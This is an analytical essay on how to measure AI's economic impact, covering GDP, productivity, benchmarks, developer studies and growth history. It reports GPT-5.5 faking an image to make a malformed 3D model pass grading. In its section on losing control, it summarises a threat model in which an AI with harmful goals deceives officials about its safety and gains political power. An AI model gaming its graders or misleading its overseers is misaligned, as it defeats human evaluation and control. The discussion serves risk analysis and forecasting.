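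The present combination of heavy AI spending and ordinary TFP growth fits both the J-curve theory and the theory that AI doesn't raise productivity much. Only the J-curve theory predicts an eventual upturn, but it doesn't predict when. Firms' spending on retraining and reorganisation would be better evidence. If they are spending little on either, there is little hidden investment to produce the upturn. A jump in productivity in 2026 would also be hard to interpret, because it could result from changes that firms made years earlier with older software.

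### How long a change takes to stand out

Suppose that yearly growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of σ points, and that AI then raises the average by d points. The average of n years of growth has a standard error of σ/√n, which is roughly how far it tends to fall from the true average by chance. A common rule is to take a change seriously once it is twice the standard error. Setting d equal to 2σ/√n and solving for n gives

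n = (2σ/d)²

With a standard deviation of 2 points, a shift of 1 point takes (2 × 2 / 1)² = 16 years to stand out, and a shift of 4 points takes one year. Productivity growth in the high-exposure industries is a little more volatile. Its standard deviation from one year to the next was about 2.35 points from early 2007 to early 2023, partly because of a jump of more than 8% in the first year of the pandemic.

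| Rise in average growth | Years needed if σ = 2 | Years needed if σ = 2.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 64 | 88 |
| 1 point | 16 | 22 |
| 2 points | 4 | 5.5 |
| 4 points | 1 | 1.4 |

The 1.6-point rise in these industries since early 2023 would need to last a little over eight years, until about 2031, to pass this test. After three years it is only 1.2 standard errors above the old average, so chance could easily explain it.

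The formula is also optimistic because it treats the old average as known exactly and each year as independent of the last, although recessions and recoveries tend to span several years. And if AI raises growth by 1 point, the measured average after 16 years has only an even chance of exceeding the threshold, because random variation is as likely to lower the average as to raise it. It takes 36 years for that chance to reach about five in six.

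AI could therefore have important effects before anyone could detect them in a growth series. An extra half a percentage point of growth for ten years would leave the economy 5% larger, but the test would need another 54 years of data to confirm the change. A change large enough to meet the thresholds for transformative growth would be obvious without the test. A jump from 3% to 15%, for example, would be six standard deviations in its first year.

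### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier warning signs of a singularity, which he defined as a point after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. In his analysis, whether this happens depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between information or machines and other inputs.

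If capital's share of income keeps rising as machines accumulate, that is a sign that machines can replace people on a large scale. The elasticity formula from the first section shows why, assuming that markets are competitive and that capital grows 100-fold while labour stays the same. Capital's share then rises from 50% to 91% if the elasticity is 2, but falls to 1% if it is 0.5, because labour becomes the scarce input and earns nearly everything.

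Nordhaus also tested whether productivity growth was speeding up, whether the economy was using more capital for each unit of output, whether the prices of capital goods were falling ever faster, and whether computers and software were becoming a larger part of the capital stock. Most of his tests were negative. The exceptions were capital's rising share of income and information technology's rising share of the capital stock. Even when he extrapolated those two trends, the earliest date he got for a singularity was around the end of this century.

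Both trends have since continued. Labour's share of output in US business outside farming fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune. Most of the other 47% is income from capital. Investment in computers and related equipment rose from an annual rate of $155 billion at the end of 2022 to $384 billion in early 2026.

The evidence is mixed on both productivity and prices. Growth in output per hour has sped up, but TFP growth hasn't. In the Federal Reserve data, the price of a trillion calculations per second fell from about $25 on Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 to about $15 on its B200 of 2025. But Korean export prices for DRAM, a type of memory chip that AI systems need in large quantities, rose 28% in the year to May 2026. One would expect roughly this kind of shortage if a bottleneck were slowing the boom.

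Wages give the clearest negative result. In Nordhaus's model, wages grow rapidly as a singularity approaches, even while labour's share of income shrinks, because each worker has much more capital. US hourly pay rose just 1.0% after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026. A falling labour share with slow wage growth has more ordinary explanations, such as firms gaining the power to charge higher prices, which would shift income to their owners without speeding up economic growth.

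## What GDP growth can miss or misstate

Even a perfect estimate of AI's contribution to GDP would leave out part of what AI does for people. GDP values goods and services at the prices buyers pay, so free ones add little to it. If a couple stops paying an accountant $300 a year and does their taxes with a free chatbot, GDP falls by $300 even though the tax return is just as good. GDP recovers once the couple spends the $300 on something else, but it still doesn't include the value of the chatbot's help.

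### Free services and time saved at home

Economists call the difference between what something is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays "consumer surplus". A project called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) tries to measure it with surveys. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person got one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refuse each amount forms a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value of a month's access.

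The average surplus was $124.50 per user per month, up from $98 in July 2025. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026, with all of the increase since March coming from new users. By comparison, consumers worldwide paid the main AI companies an estimated $14.2 billion in 2025.

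The average depends heavily on a small share of users. Half of users would give up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. Counted at exactly $500 each, that 12% adds $60 to the average, about half of it. Some of them may value AI at much more than $500, which would make the estimate too low. But the question was hypothetical, and people may ask for more in a survey than they would really accept.

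Even if these figures are accurate, including them wouldn't change the growth rate much. The surplus rose by $67 billion in the year to July 2026, which would add about 0.2 percentage points to growth in an economy that produces roughly $30 trillion a year.

GDP also leaves out unpaid work at home, such as cooking and childcare, although BEA has tracked its value in a separate account for nearly 30 years. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses internet browsing records to study how AI changes this work. Stanford University (2026) reports that generative AI made people 76% to 176% more efficient at digital chores such as job hunting and planning trips. At those rates, a chore that used to take an hour would take 22 to 34 minutes. As UCLA Anderson Review points out, the records don't cover smartphones, so they can't show how people spend their unpaid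 time overall.

### Paying the same for much better AI

If a company spends $1 million on AI in each of two years but gets 16 times as much useful output in the second, spending figures show no growth. Real GDP is supposed to capture the improvement by adjusting prices for quality, but this is hard for something that changes as quickly as AI.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate how fast AI output would grow if fully adjusted for quality. They track the lowest price at which developers sell AI with a given benchmark performance, account for newer models' longer answers, and find that the price of AI output falls 94% a year. US spending on AI computing rose 142% in 2025, to $219 billion, while quality-adjusted AI production rose more than 2,200%.

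"AI GDP" is a proposed statistic that treats the AI industry as a separate economy, which imports electricity and labour and sells AI services to everyone else. AI GDP was about $250 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. It grew 145% in nominal terms and over 2,600% in real terms.

Very little of this would show up in ordinary GDP even with perfect price data, because companies use most AI output to make other things. Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound, which assumes that all the quality gains pass through to final products, is an extra 2 percentage points of US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. The true effect is probably much smaller, because a model can improve greatly on benchmarks while the contracts it drafts become only slightly more useful. Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that the error is currently large enough to change the headline growth rate much, and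 they accept earlier findings that mismeasurement of the internet and other digital technology was too small to explain weak productivity growth.

Better computer chips were useful only as far as people had time to use them, which limited how much output GDP statistics could miss. Future AI that replaces workers might not have that limit, so the statistics could miss more.

### How cheap goods lose their weight

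Real GDP growth is an average of the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by the good's share of spending:

real growth = sum over all goods of (share of spending × quantity growth)

Statisticians update the spending shares every year and link the yearly growth rates together, which makes the index "chained". A good that gets much cheaper can therefore lose its influence on GDP just as its output starts growing rapidly.

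Suppose a good makes up 2% of spending and has a demand elasticity of 0.5, meaning that a 1% price cut raises the quantity people buy by about 0.5%. For the quantity to double each year, the price has to fall by three quarters each year, so spending on the good halves annually.

| Year | Quantity at start of year | Price at start of year | Share of spending | Points added to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
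| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 1% | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 1/64 | 0.25% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 512 | 1/262,144 | 0.004% | 0.004 |

The contributions add up to about 4 points, however large the quantity becomes. BEA's Fisher index, which averages the results from start-of-year and end-of-year prices, would lower the total to about 2.5 points. Goods that stay expensive end up with most of the weight, so slow tasks can hold back real output even when machines do everything else very quickly.

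Keeping the first year's prices would avoid the shrinking weight but give an absurd result. After ten years the quantity is 1,024 times larger, so the economy would appear to have grown 21-fold even if nothing else had changed. The chained index is much closer to what buyers gain, because under this example's demand curve, making the good completely free would be worth only about 4% of total spending to them.

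AI doesn't currently fit the example, because spending on it has risen while its price has fallen. Its weight in the economy is therefore growing. That could change if people eventually have all the AI output they want, or if competition pushes prices down faster than use expands.

### New goods and full automation

Price indexes are known to miss gains from new products. If people would have paid $1,000 for the first mobile phones and they go on sale at $400, the index misses the $600 gain. Korinek and McKelvey cite an estimate that leaving out mobile phones made the official US index of telecommunications prices rise about 2.3 points a year too fast. Surveys like GDP-B's could in principle fix this.

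The economist Philip Trammell has a more fundamental objection, which would remain even if statisticians measured every price and quantity perfectly. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), he illustrates it with an economy that at first makes a single good and grows 2% a year. Each time the quantity of this good doubles, an extra unit becomes half as valuable to people. AI then automates all production and makes a new good possible, and every extra unit of the new good is worth the same as the last.

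Suppose one industry makes an old good and another makes a new one, and productivity in both grows 30% a year for 14 years. People already have as much of the old good as they want at its current price, so all the extra capacity goes into the new one. By the end, they have about 66 units of the new good for each unit of the old. Then production of the new good stops growing, while output of the old one starts doubling every year. The old good's price halves each time its quantity doubles, so its share of spending stays at 1/67. GDP growth weights each good's growth by its share of spending, so GDP grows by 100% divided by 67, or about 1.5% a year.

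If nobody had invented the new good, measured growth would have reached 100%. People are much better off with it, but the economy grows more slowly than it did before automation.

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, traces the problem to how people's spending changes as they get richer. Real consumption would reliably track wellbeing if everyone had the same tastes and rich and poor people divided their budgets among goods in the same proportions, but a billionaire spends a far smaller share on food than somebody who is starving. He imagines an economy where food output grows 5% a year until somebody invents string quartets, whose output grows 1% a year once they are established. People gradually spend nearly everything on quartets, and GDP growth falls towards 1%. If the quartets then disappeared, GDP would end up lower than if they had never existed, even though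 people would have just as much food.

Jess Riedel replied in a comment on Trammell's post that the result comes from assumptions about what people want and has little to do with automation. The same changes in demand accompanied past productivity gains, so he thinks history is still a reasonable guide. If at least some people have unlimited ambitions, such as exploring other galaxies, he expects very capable AI to produce rapid GDP growth. His reply is a good reason not to treat 1.5% as a forecast. But automation could easily change demand more than past technologies did, because systems that can make every existing product would probably also invent many new ones.

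Trammell himself doesn't predict slow growth. He notes that some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year and thinks that robots building robots could eventually multiply at least as fast, which would allow growth far beyond any threshold for transformative AI. But he also sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources, permanently limits GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. Overall, he gives roughly even odds that growth will peak at no more than ten times today's rate.

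### Losing control before growth speeds up

GDP may also be a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that what matters for AI risk is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. He sees no strong reason to expect this point to coincide with faster economic growth, because AI may need different abilities to take control than to speed up the world economy, and the two effects may take different amounts of time to appear.

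Faster growth requires AI that is cheap enough to do many people's jobs, and it also requires new factories, product tests and customers, but political influence might require much less. Kokotajlo suggests that a single system costing a million dollars a day could become the power behind a political faction, though it would be far too expensive to replace office workers. An AI system with harmful goals might only have to persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid. Governments in an arms race might also keep their best systems off the market, so the technology could exist without adding much to GDP.

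Kokotajlo's main historical precedent is colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objected that growth was already speeding up by 1700. Kokotajlo agreed that GDP in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world GDP, because growth should accelerate there first, but he thought most of his argument still held.

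There are many more ways for AI to be useful than to take over, so one might expect some economic warning before a takeover. Kokotajlo replies that noticeably faster growth might require AI to automate something like 30% of the tasks people do, and by then it might also be able to take over. This is plausible, but he offers no evidence that takeover is easier than automating that many tasks, and he says himself that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates. His argument works best as a warning against treating normal GDP growth as proof of safety, and it doesn't make GDP a bad measure of AI's economic effects.

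### The case for GDP

GDP combines millions of products using the prices people pay for them. The designers of any other index of economic progress have to decide how many haircuts are worth one heart operation, while market prices at least reflect choices people make with their own money. GDP is also hard to game. An AI company can train a model to do well on a particular test, but it can't keep an economy's growth higher for years unless customers find its products worth buying. A boom in data centre construction can raise GDP sooner, but only temporarily.

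Trammell accepts that GDP tracks prosperity well between countries and over short and long periods, but he objects to using it to compare possible futures with different technologies. His objection matters much less for the next few years, when most of what people buy will still be familiar, than it would after full automation.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth, partly because extra income does little for wellbeing once people's needs are met. This is an argument about what governments should aim for. GDP could still be a useful measure of how fast the economy is changing, even if the change were bad.

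### What else one could measure

Energy use needs no price index and is hard to fake. It would be a good indicator of an industrial boom in which robots build more robots and factories. Trammell recommends it for measuring how fast civilisation uses up its available resources. But energy use misses improvements in efficiency. In Korinek and McKelvey's estimates for 2025, the AI industry's spending on electricity doubled, while its computing output tripled and its quality-adjusted output rose about 24-fold. Energy use could also miss the value of a new medicine that saves millions of lives but needs hardly any extra energy.

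Counts of physical output, such as tonnes of steel or numbers of robots, avoid the problem of shrinking weights if each is considered separately, but the problem returns in another form when they are combined. Riedel considers asking how many times over the economy could produce everything it makes today, but the answer would depend mostly on whichever product had improved least. Valuing everything at old prices would instead let the most improved products dominate. A transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949, and at that price the nearly 10²¹ transistors now made each year would be worth vastly more than everything else in the economy. A count of robots would therefore be most useful for answering a narrow question, such as whether machines have started to multiply without much human labour.

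Capital's share of income, one of Nordhaus's warning signs, also needs no adjustment for quality, because it is one sum of money divided by another. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, it rises from 40% to 55% by 2030. Trammell suggests that governments could agree in advance on policies that start when the share passes a set level, such as a basic income that begins to grow once capital receives 80% of income. But the share can mislead, because market power can raise it without any automation and scarce human labour can lower it during rapid automation.

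Faster research could be the earliest sign of transformative AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that human research effort grows less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast. If AI's contribution came to rival that of human researchers, total research effort would suddenly grow much faster, perhaps years before the discoveries reached the market. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because research still depends on physical work such as experiments.

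Research effort is only an input to discovery, and diminishing returns could offset part of its growth. Discoveries have no natural unit, and counting papers or patents would be a poor measure because AI can produce many of them whether or not they contain anything useful.

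## Comparing benchmark scores with growth rates

Researchers can test a new AI model within days of its release, often years before it could have a visible effect on national accounts. Benchmarks may therefore give the earliest warning of faster growth. But a higher score raises GDP only if the model also saves people time, companies start using it, and the time saved leads to more or better products, and much of the gain can be lost at these steps.

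### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark is a poor guide to long-run progress because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI finds that this usually takes one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts many benchmarks on one scale, using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). If models A and B have scores on one benchmark, and B and C have scores on another, B's scores make it possible to compare A with C.

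The statistics resemble those behind school exams. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness s, chosen so that predicted scores come close to the real ones:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a steepness of 0.2. A model with an ECI of 135 would score 12%, one at 145 would score 50%, and one at 155 would score 88%. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the leading models' scores would rise from 12% to 88% in about 17 months. After that, their scores would hardly differ.

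In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 150 for GPT-5 about a year earlier. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the scale has no natural zero, a rise of 14 points a year can't be converted into a percentage or compared with 3% growth in GDP.

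The index is also noisy. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4, a range as wide as half a year of progress. ECI can also overstate the performance an ordinary customer gets, because it uses each model's best result across different settings, such as reasoning effort.

### Time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, expresses capability in hours of human work. Its suite has 228 tasks, mostly related to software. Engineers attempt each task under time, usually about four of them, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. AI models then try the same tasks several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

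log odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. How long the AI takes doesn't matter.

The horizon is much shorter if the work has to be reliable. If b is 0.6, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by 45%, and a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours.

GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's chart ends with that model. METR's task suite has too few long tasks to show whether a newer model has a horizon of 20 hours or 200.

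The units are also less even than they look. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human completion time and used an expert's estimate instead. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape of the curve, they found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

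### Tests built from paid work

Some newer benchmarks use tasks that somebody would pay for. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, such as preparing a quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and pick the better one or call it a tie. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied another 14%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

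A score of 74% doesn't mean that AI could do 74% of the work in these occupations. Each task comes with a complete brief and all the files it needs, but an office worker often has to find out what the client wants and which of several spreadsheets is current. The test also includes 30 tasks for every occupation, however many people work in it. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores well on such tests to change jobs by moving people from doing tasks to delegating and checking them.

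*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that tests AI on real freelance projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes the 240 projects, which include product animations, floor plans and music arrangements. Each project took a freelancer 29 hours on average, and together they cost clients about $144,000. The index excludes projects that need physical work or direct contact with the client. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

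The best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index was released. In the latest results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% (38 projects), Opus 4.8 on 8.3% (20) and GPT-5.5 on 6.3% (15). The last two models differ by only five projects.

Better testing conditions probably account for some of the improvement. Models originally had one hour per project, but now they have up to 24, along with more software and a second AI that criticises drafts. Cost also matters, since Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and half of the original projects had cost clients $200 or less.

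In February 2026, the top scores were 74% on GDPval and only 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham attribute the second score to the length of the projects and to models' weakness with images, video and other media. The Center for AI Safety later found that models were no less successful on projects that took people longer, which casts doubt on length as an explanation. This also means that METR's method doesn't work for this kind of freelance work.

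AI judges can also inflate benchmark scores. When the Center for AI Safety tried one, it passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, nearly three times the rate human graders gave. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was malformed. Catching this required opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI judges still do badly.

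### From a score to a faster task

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and takes about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% and takes about 75 minutes. The time such a system saves depends on more than its score.

Suppose a task takes an office worker an hour. She spends 5 minutes describing it to the AI and 10 minutes checking the result, and does the task herself if the AI fails. If the AI succeeds 73% of the time, she needs 5 + 10 + 0.27 × 60 minutes on average, or about 31 minutes, so she works 1.9 times as fast. If checking takes 30 minutes, the average is 51 minutes and she works only 1.2 times as fast. With the same score, she could even be slower than without the AI if she tends to miss its mistakes and has to fix them later.

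Results from software development vary about as much as this example suggests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI. It also cites a study in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI, though that study tested tools from early 2025.

### How many firms use AI

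The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of US firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, also published that month, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

The share of firms using AI doesn't measure how much of their work involves it. A company where one person drafts emails with a chatbot can count as a user, just like one where AI writes most of the software. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a classifier trained to recognise AI-written Python functions. Adoption can also be very uneven. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had signed or written just over 5% of public commits (saved bundles of code changes)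 on the code-sharing site GitHub by early 2026, according to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). At the software company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of code changes carried an AI label by April 2026.

### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, that company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. He and his colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 before the announcement to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

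Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Only about 12 percentage points of this came when developers started using AI, and the rest built up as they used it more.

The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. One method, which compares adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI, lowers the estimated average effect of adoption from 42% to 14%. That method may be too strict, because it treats much of the rapid growth in early 2026 as a general time trend, even though AI tools were improving at the same time.

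Developers could also have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The main downside was in reviewing, where each reviewer's load doubled and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but this is a crude measure of quality, and He and colleagues didn't measure what the extra code was worth to customers.

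The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use, and much of its code was fairly new. He and colleagues consider its results an upper bound for the industry. In repositories created before 2022, the estimated gain from adoption was only 12% and not statistically significant.

### More code than software

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had access to such tools. They then compared how much the two developers in each pair produced at successive stages, from lines of code to releases, the packaged versions that users can install.

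| Output per developer | With autocomplete | With autocomplete and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 times | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 1.5 times | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 1.1 times | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

The same analysis was run on two products without AI, to check that the results didn't just reflect bursts of enthusiasm. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and the software tool Docker raised them by 23%, far less than the AI tools did.

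Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. A simple bottleneck could produce this gap. Suppose coding is a share s of the work behind a release, AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. If releases come out 1.3 times as fast, then

1 / 1.3 = (1 − s) + s / 2.8

and s is about 0.36. Coding would be 36% of the work, and even instant coding would raise releases only 1.56 times. This is an illustration and not an estimate by Demirer and colleagues. It treats commits as a measure of coding speed, and the two growth figures don't cover quite the same tools. The figure for commits includes autonomous agents, but Demirer and colleagues couldn't estimate those agents' effect on releases. Leaving them out of both figures lowers the rise in commits to about 2.4 times and raises coding's share to 40%.

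Demirer and colleagues' own model is stricter. At each stage, the output of the previous stage combines with human effort, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.25. If output at one stage is multiplied by A while human effort at the next stays fixed, output at the next stage is multiplied by

(0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

With an unlimited supply of code, the formula gives 59% more files. Applying it again gives 32% more commits, and after three further stages the gain falls to 9% more releases. This 9% limit is much lower than the 56% in the simpler calculation, where developers could spend the time they saved on other work. Actual releases rose more than 9% because coding agents also help at later stages.

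Counting releases can understate the benefit, because a team that publishes an update every month might put twice as many features into each one. But app store data suggests that more software hasn't meant more use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from at most about 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, yet the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Customers may take longer than three months to find good new apps, and these figures exclude the software that companies write for themselves.

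### From firms to GDP

McKinsey found that 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. The effect could still have grown at companies that were already benefiting. Profits can also stay flat while output grows, because competition may lead companies to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices.

Even a large gain in one industry has a limited effect on the whole economy. Software makes up about 2% of US output. If every software producer sold 30% more at today's prices using the same resources, GDP would rise by a one-time 0.6%. Assuming that output rose as much as commits would give 3.6%. Software can also make other industries more productive, but those industries have their own delays, and economy-wide productivity statistics don't yet show a clear effect.

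### What AI companies' revenue measures

AI companies' revenue is an intermediate measure between benchmark scores and GDP. Unlike a test score, it shows that somebody found the product worth paying for, and it is available much sooner than reliable productivity figures. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that it was close to $70 billion, but that figure is uncertain because The Business Times had reported a little over $40 billion in August. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a source cited by Reuters. Annualised revenue is typically a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it can be far above what a fast-growing company earned in the past year.

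Revenue overstates a company's value added because it includes what the company pays other businesses for inputs. Suppose an AI company sells $10 billion of services and pays $6 billion to rent computers. Its value added is $4 billion. The other $6 billion is also the cloud provider's revenue, so adding the two companies' revenues would count it twice. If the AI company's customers are businesses, the $10 billion is also part of their costs. A call centre that replaces $10 million of wages with $10 million of AI, and answers the same number of calls, leaves GDP unchanged unless the people it lays off produce something elsewhere.

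Revenue also understates growth in use when prices fall quickly, and it overstates the benefits if customers are still experimenting or are start-ups spending investors' money. It leaves out what free users gain.

Still, revenue puts a useful limit on forecasts. With the higher OpenAI figure, the two companies' combined annual revenue rate is about $135 billion, or 0.45% of US GDP, though they sell worldwide. If it tripled every year for three years, it would reach about 12% of today's US GDP. Either AI would then be changing the economy enough that the effect would almost certainly show up in economic statistics, or customers would be cutting a lot of other spending to pay for it. If AI revenue levels off at 1% of GDP, that would therefore be evidence against predictions of explosive growth soon.

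### What a surprise in each measure should change

| Measure | Lead time | Noise | Ease of gaming | Coverage | What a surprise should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | Often years before any effect on growth | About half a year of progress | Moderate: developers can train for tests | Many short tests | When AI might gain new abilities |
| Time horizon | Often years | High above 16 hours | Moderate | Mostly software | How soon AI could handle long software projects |
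| Tests from paid work | Months to years | A few projects can change the ranking | Harder with human judges | Self-contained digital work | The share of tasks AI could do |
| Adoption surveys | Months to years | Depends on the question | Low, but firms may exaggerate | Firms of all kinds, with little on depth of use | How fast the gains could spread |
| Developer and firm studies | Months | High, since few are randomised | High if the measure is a target | A few firms or one industry | How much bottlenecks reduce the gains |
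| AI revenue | Months | Moderate, with unclear definitions | Moderate | Paid use only | How much customers value AI |
| GDP and productivity | None | Can hide a one-point change for over a decade | Low | All market output | Whether AI has already raised growth |

The strongest argument for watching benchmarks is that growth statistics could change too late. Bottlenecks add to the delay because they can hide progress until AI removes them. In the example where coding was 36% of the work, speeding up coding alone raised releases to 1.3 times their original rate. Speeding up half of the remaining work by the same factor would raise them to 1.8 times, and speeding up all of it would raise them to 2.8 times. Because the last improvements would bring the largest gains, slow growth today is weak evidence that growth will stay slow.

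The argument for waiting for economic data is that benchmark scores may keep rising without much effect on the jobs that hold back output. Benchmark designers need tasks they can describe fully and grade consistently, and developers can train AI on such tasks more easily than on work where nobody knows the right answer for months. This argument is consistent with a score of 74% on GDPval and an unchanged share of companies reporting higher profits.

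The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI will take over the later stages of work. Demirer and colleagues find some evidence that it will. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, which suggests that newer tools help directly with later stages instead of only supplying more code. If this continues, releases should start to catch up with commits, and people should use more of the new software. A forecast of 15% growth within a few years would be much more credible if both happened first in software, where AI adoption is already high.

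## Using the history of world growth as a base rate

Benchmarks and adoption surveys cover only the past few years. Another way to judge a forecast of 15% or 30% growth is to ask how often growth has sped up that much before. Forecasters call the historical frequency of an event its base rate, and many start from it before considering what is special about the current case. For economic growth, the base rate depends heavily on how far back one looks.

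### Two conflicting trends

Since the late nineteenth century, output per person in the richest countries has grown about 2% a year. Someone who starts from this record will expect growth to continue at that rate or slow down. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, considers it reasonable on this view to expect GWP growth to settle at 2.5% a year or lower, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries will eventually finish catching up.

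Over the longer record, growth has accelerated. Davidson finds that GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900. The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took more than 6,000 years, and the next took about 500. The averages below come from Roodman's data, which Davidson also used.

| Period | Average GWP growth per year |
|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% |
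| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.13% |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.3% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% |

On these averages, growth passed 3% only after 1950, so Davidson's date looks early. Growth also didn't rise steadily, slowing for most of the first millennium and again since 1973. If the intervals between tenfold increases in growth had kept shrinking at the same rate, growth would have reached 30% by about 1940 on Davidson's dates, or by about 2000 if it passed 3% in 1950.

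### Hanson's growth modes

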